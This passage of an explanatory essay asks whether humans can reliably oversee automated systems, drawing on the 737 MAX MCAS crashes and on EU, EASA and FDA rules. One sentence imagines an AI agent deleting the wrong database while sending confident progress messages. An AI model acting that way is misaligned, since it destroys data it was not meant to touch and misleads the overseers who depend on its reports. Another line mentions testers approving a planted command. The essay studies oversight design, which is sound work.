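Some systems need a miss rate of no more than one in 1,000. Showing that operators meet this limit takes about 3,000 trials without a miss. Few organisations can run that many realistic sessions with long quiet periods. Those that can't have no direct evidence that people are reliable enough, and should design the system so that safety depends less on people taking over.

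### The 737 MAX

A test is of little use, even with many trials, if it leaves out what makes the failure hard to handle. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a sensor wrongly indicated that the wings were meeting the air at a dangerously steep angle. Software called MCAS responded by repeatedly moving part of the tail to push the nose down.

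Boeing assumed that if MCAS moved the tail when it should not, pilots would recognise the problem quickly, counter it with the normal controls and, if necessary, switch off the motor that moves the tail. It had pilots try this in a simulator. But the NTSB found in its 2019 report on the assumptions behind the safety assessment that Boeing had simulated only the movement of the tail, without the faulty sensor that could cause it.

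A faulty sensor can also make the control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. The crews on the accident flights had to deal with several warnings while the nose kept going down, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The simulator test had shown that pilots could handle one symptom, but the safety assessment relied on their handling the whole failure.

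Boeing's assumption had some basis. The day before the Indonesian crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and eventually switched off the motor, although they had a third pilot in the cockpit to help. But of the three crews who met the fault in flight, only that one recovered. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee. An ordinary crew facing several alarms could take that long too.

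The NTSB recommended that safety assessments consider how all the alerts and indications in the cockpit affect pilots' recognition and response. Tests of other automated systems should do the same for their operators. For example, a company testing whether a programmer can stop an agent that is deleting the wrong database should also show the programmer the confident progress messages the agent would be sending.

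### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The people overseeing them must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
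- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

Another article requires organisations that use such systems to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. Most companies now have until December 2027 (McClune, 2026, *AI's human in the loop means you*), and AI built into certain regulated products has a later deadline.

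Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, published guidance in 2024 that classifies AI by how people and the AI divide the work. At level 1, the AI assists people with information or decisions, which is decision support. At level 2, people and AI work together, and the AI can carry out some decisions under human direction or supervision. Level 3 covers more independent systems, up to those that no person supervises. The guidance covers only levels 1 and 2 in detail, and in it EASA asks developers to address issues such as explanation and human error. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

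Under US law, some clinical decision support software for health professionals is not regulated as a medical device. To qualify for this exemption, the software must let professionals review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images do not qualify. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on these conditions and became more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Even when the software lets doctors review its reasons, a busy doctor might not do so.

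None of these three sets of rules specifies a maximum miss rate or a minimum number of trials. The UN regulation on lane keeping is more concrete and sets times for warnings and for the fallback. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that official frameworks contain little about whether people can realistically do what is asked of them.

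The word "effectively" in Article 14 could support a demand for evidence, but the article does not specify what evidence would be enough. A working stop button makes intervention possible, but an operator still has to notice the problem, decide to press the button and do so in time. The operator in Tempe had a brake pedal and a steering wheel, and every tester in Anthropic's planted-command study could have refused the dangerous command, yet most approved it. A regulator or buyer who wants to know whether oversight works should ask which failures the company tested, on whom, how many people missed them and how long the others took to respond.
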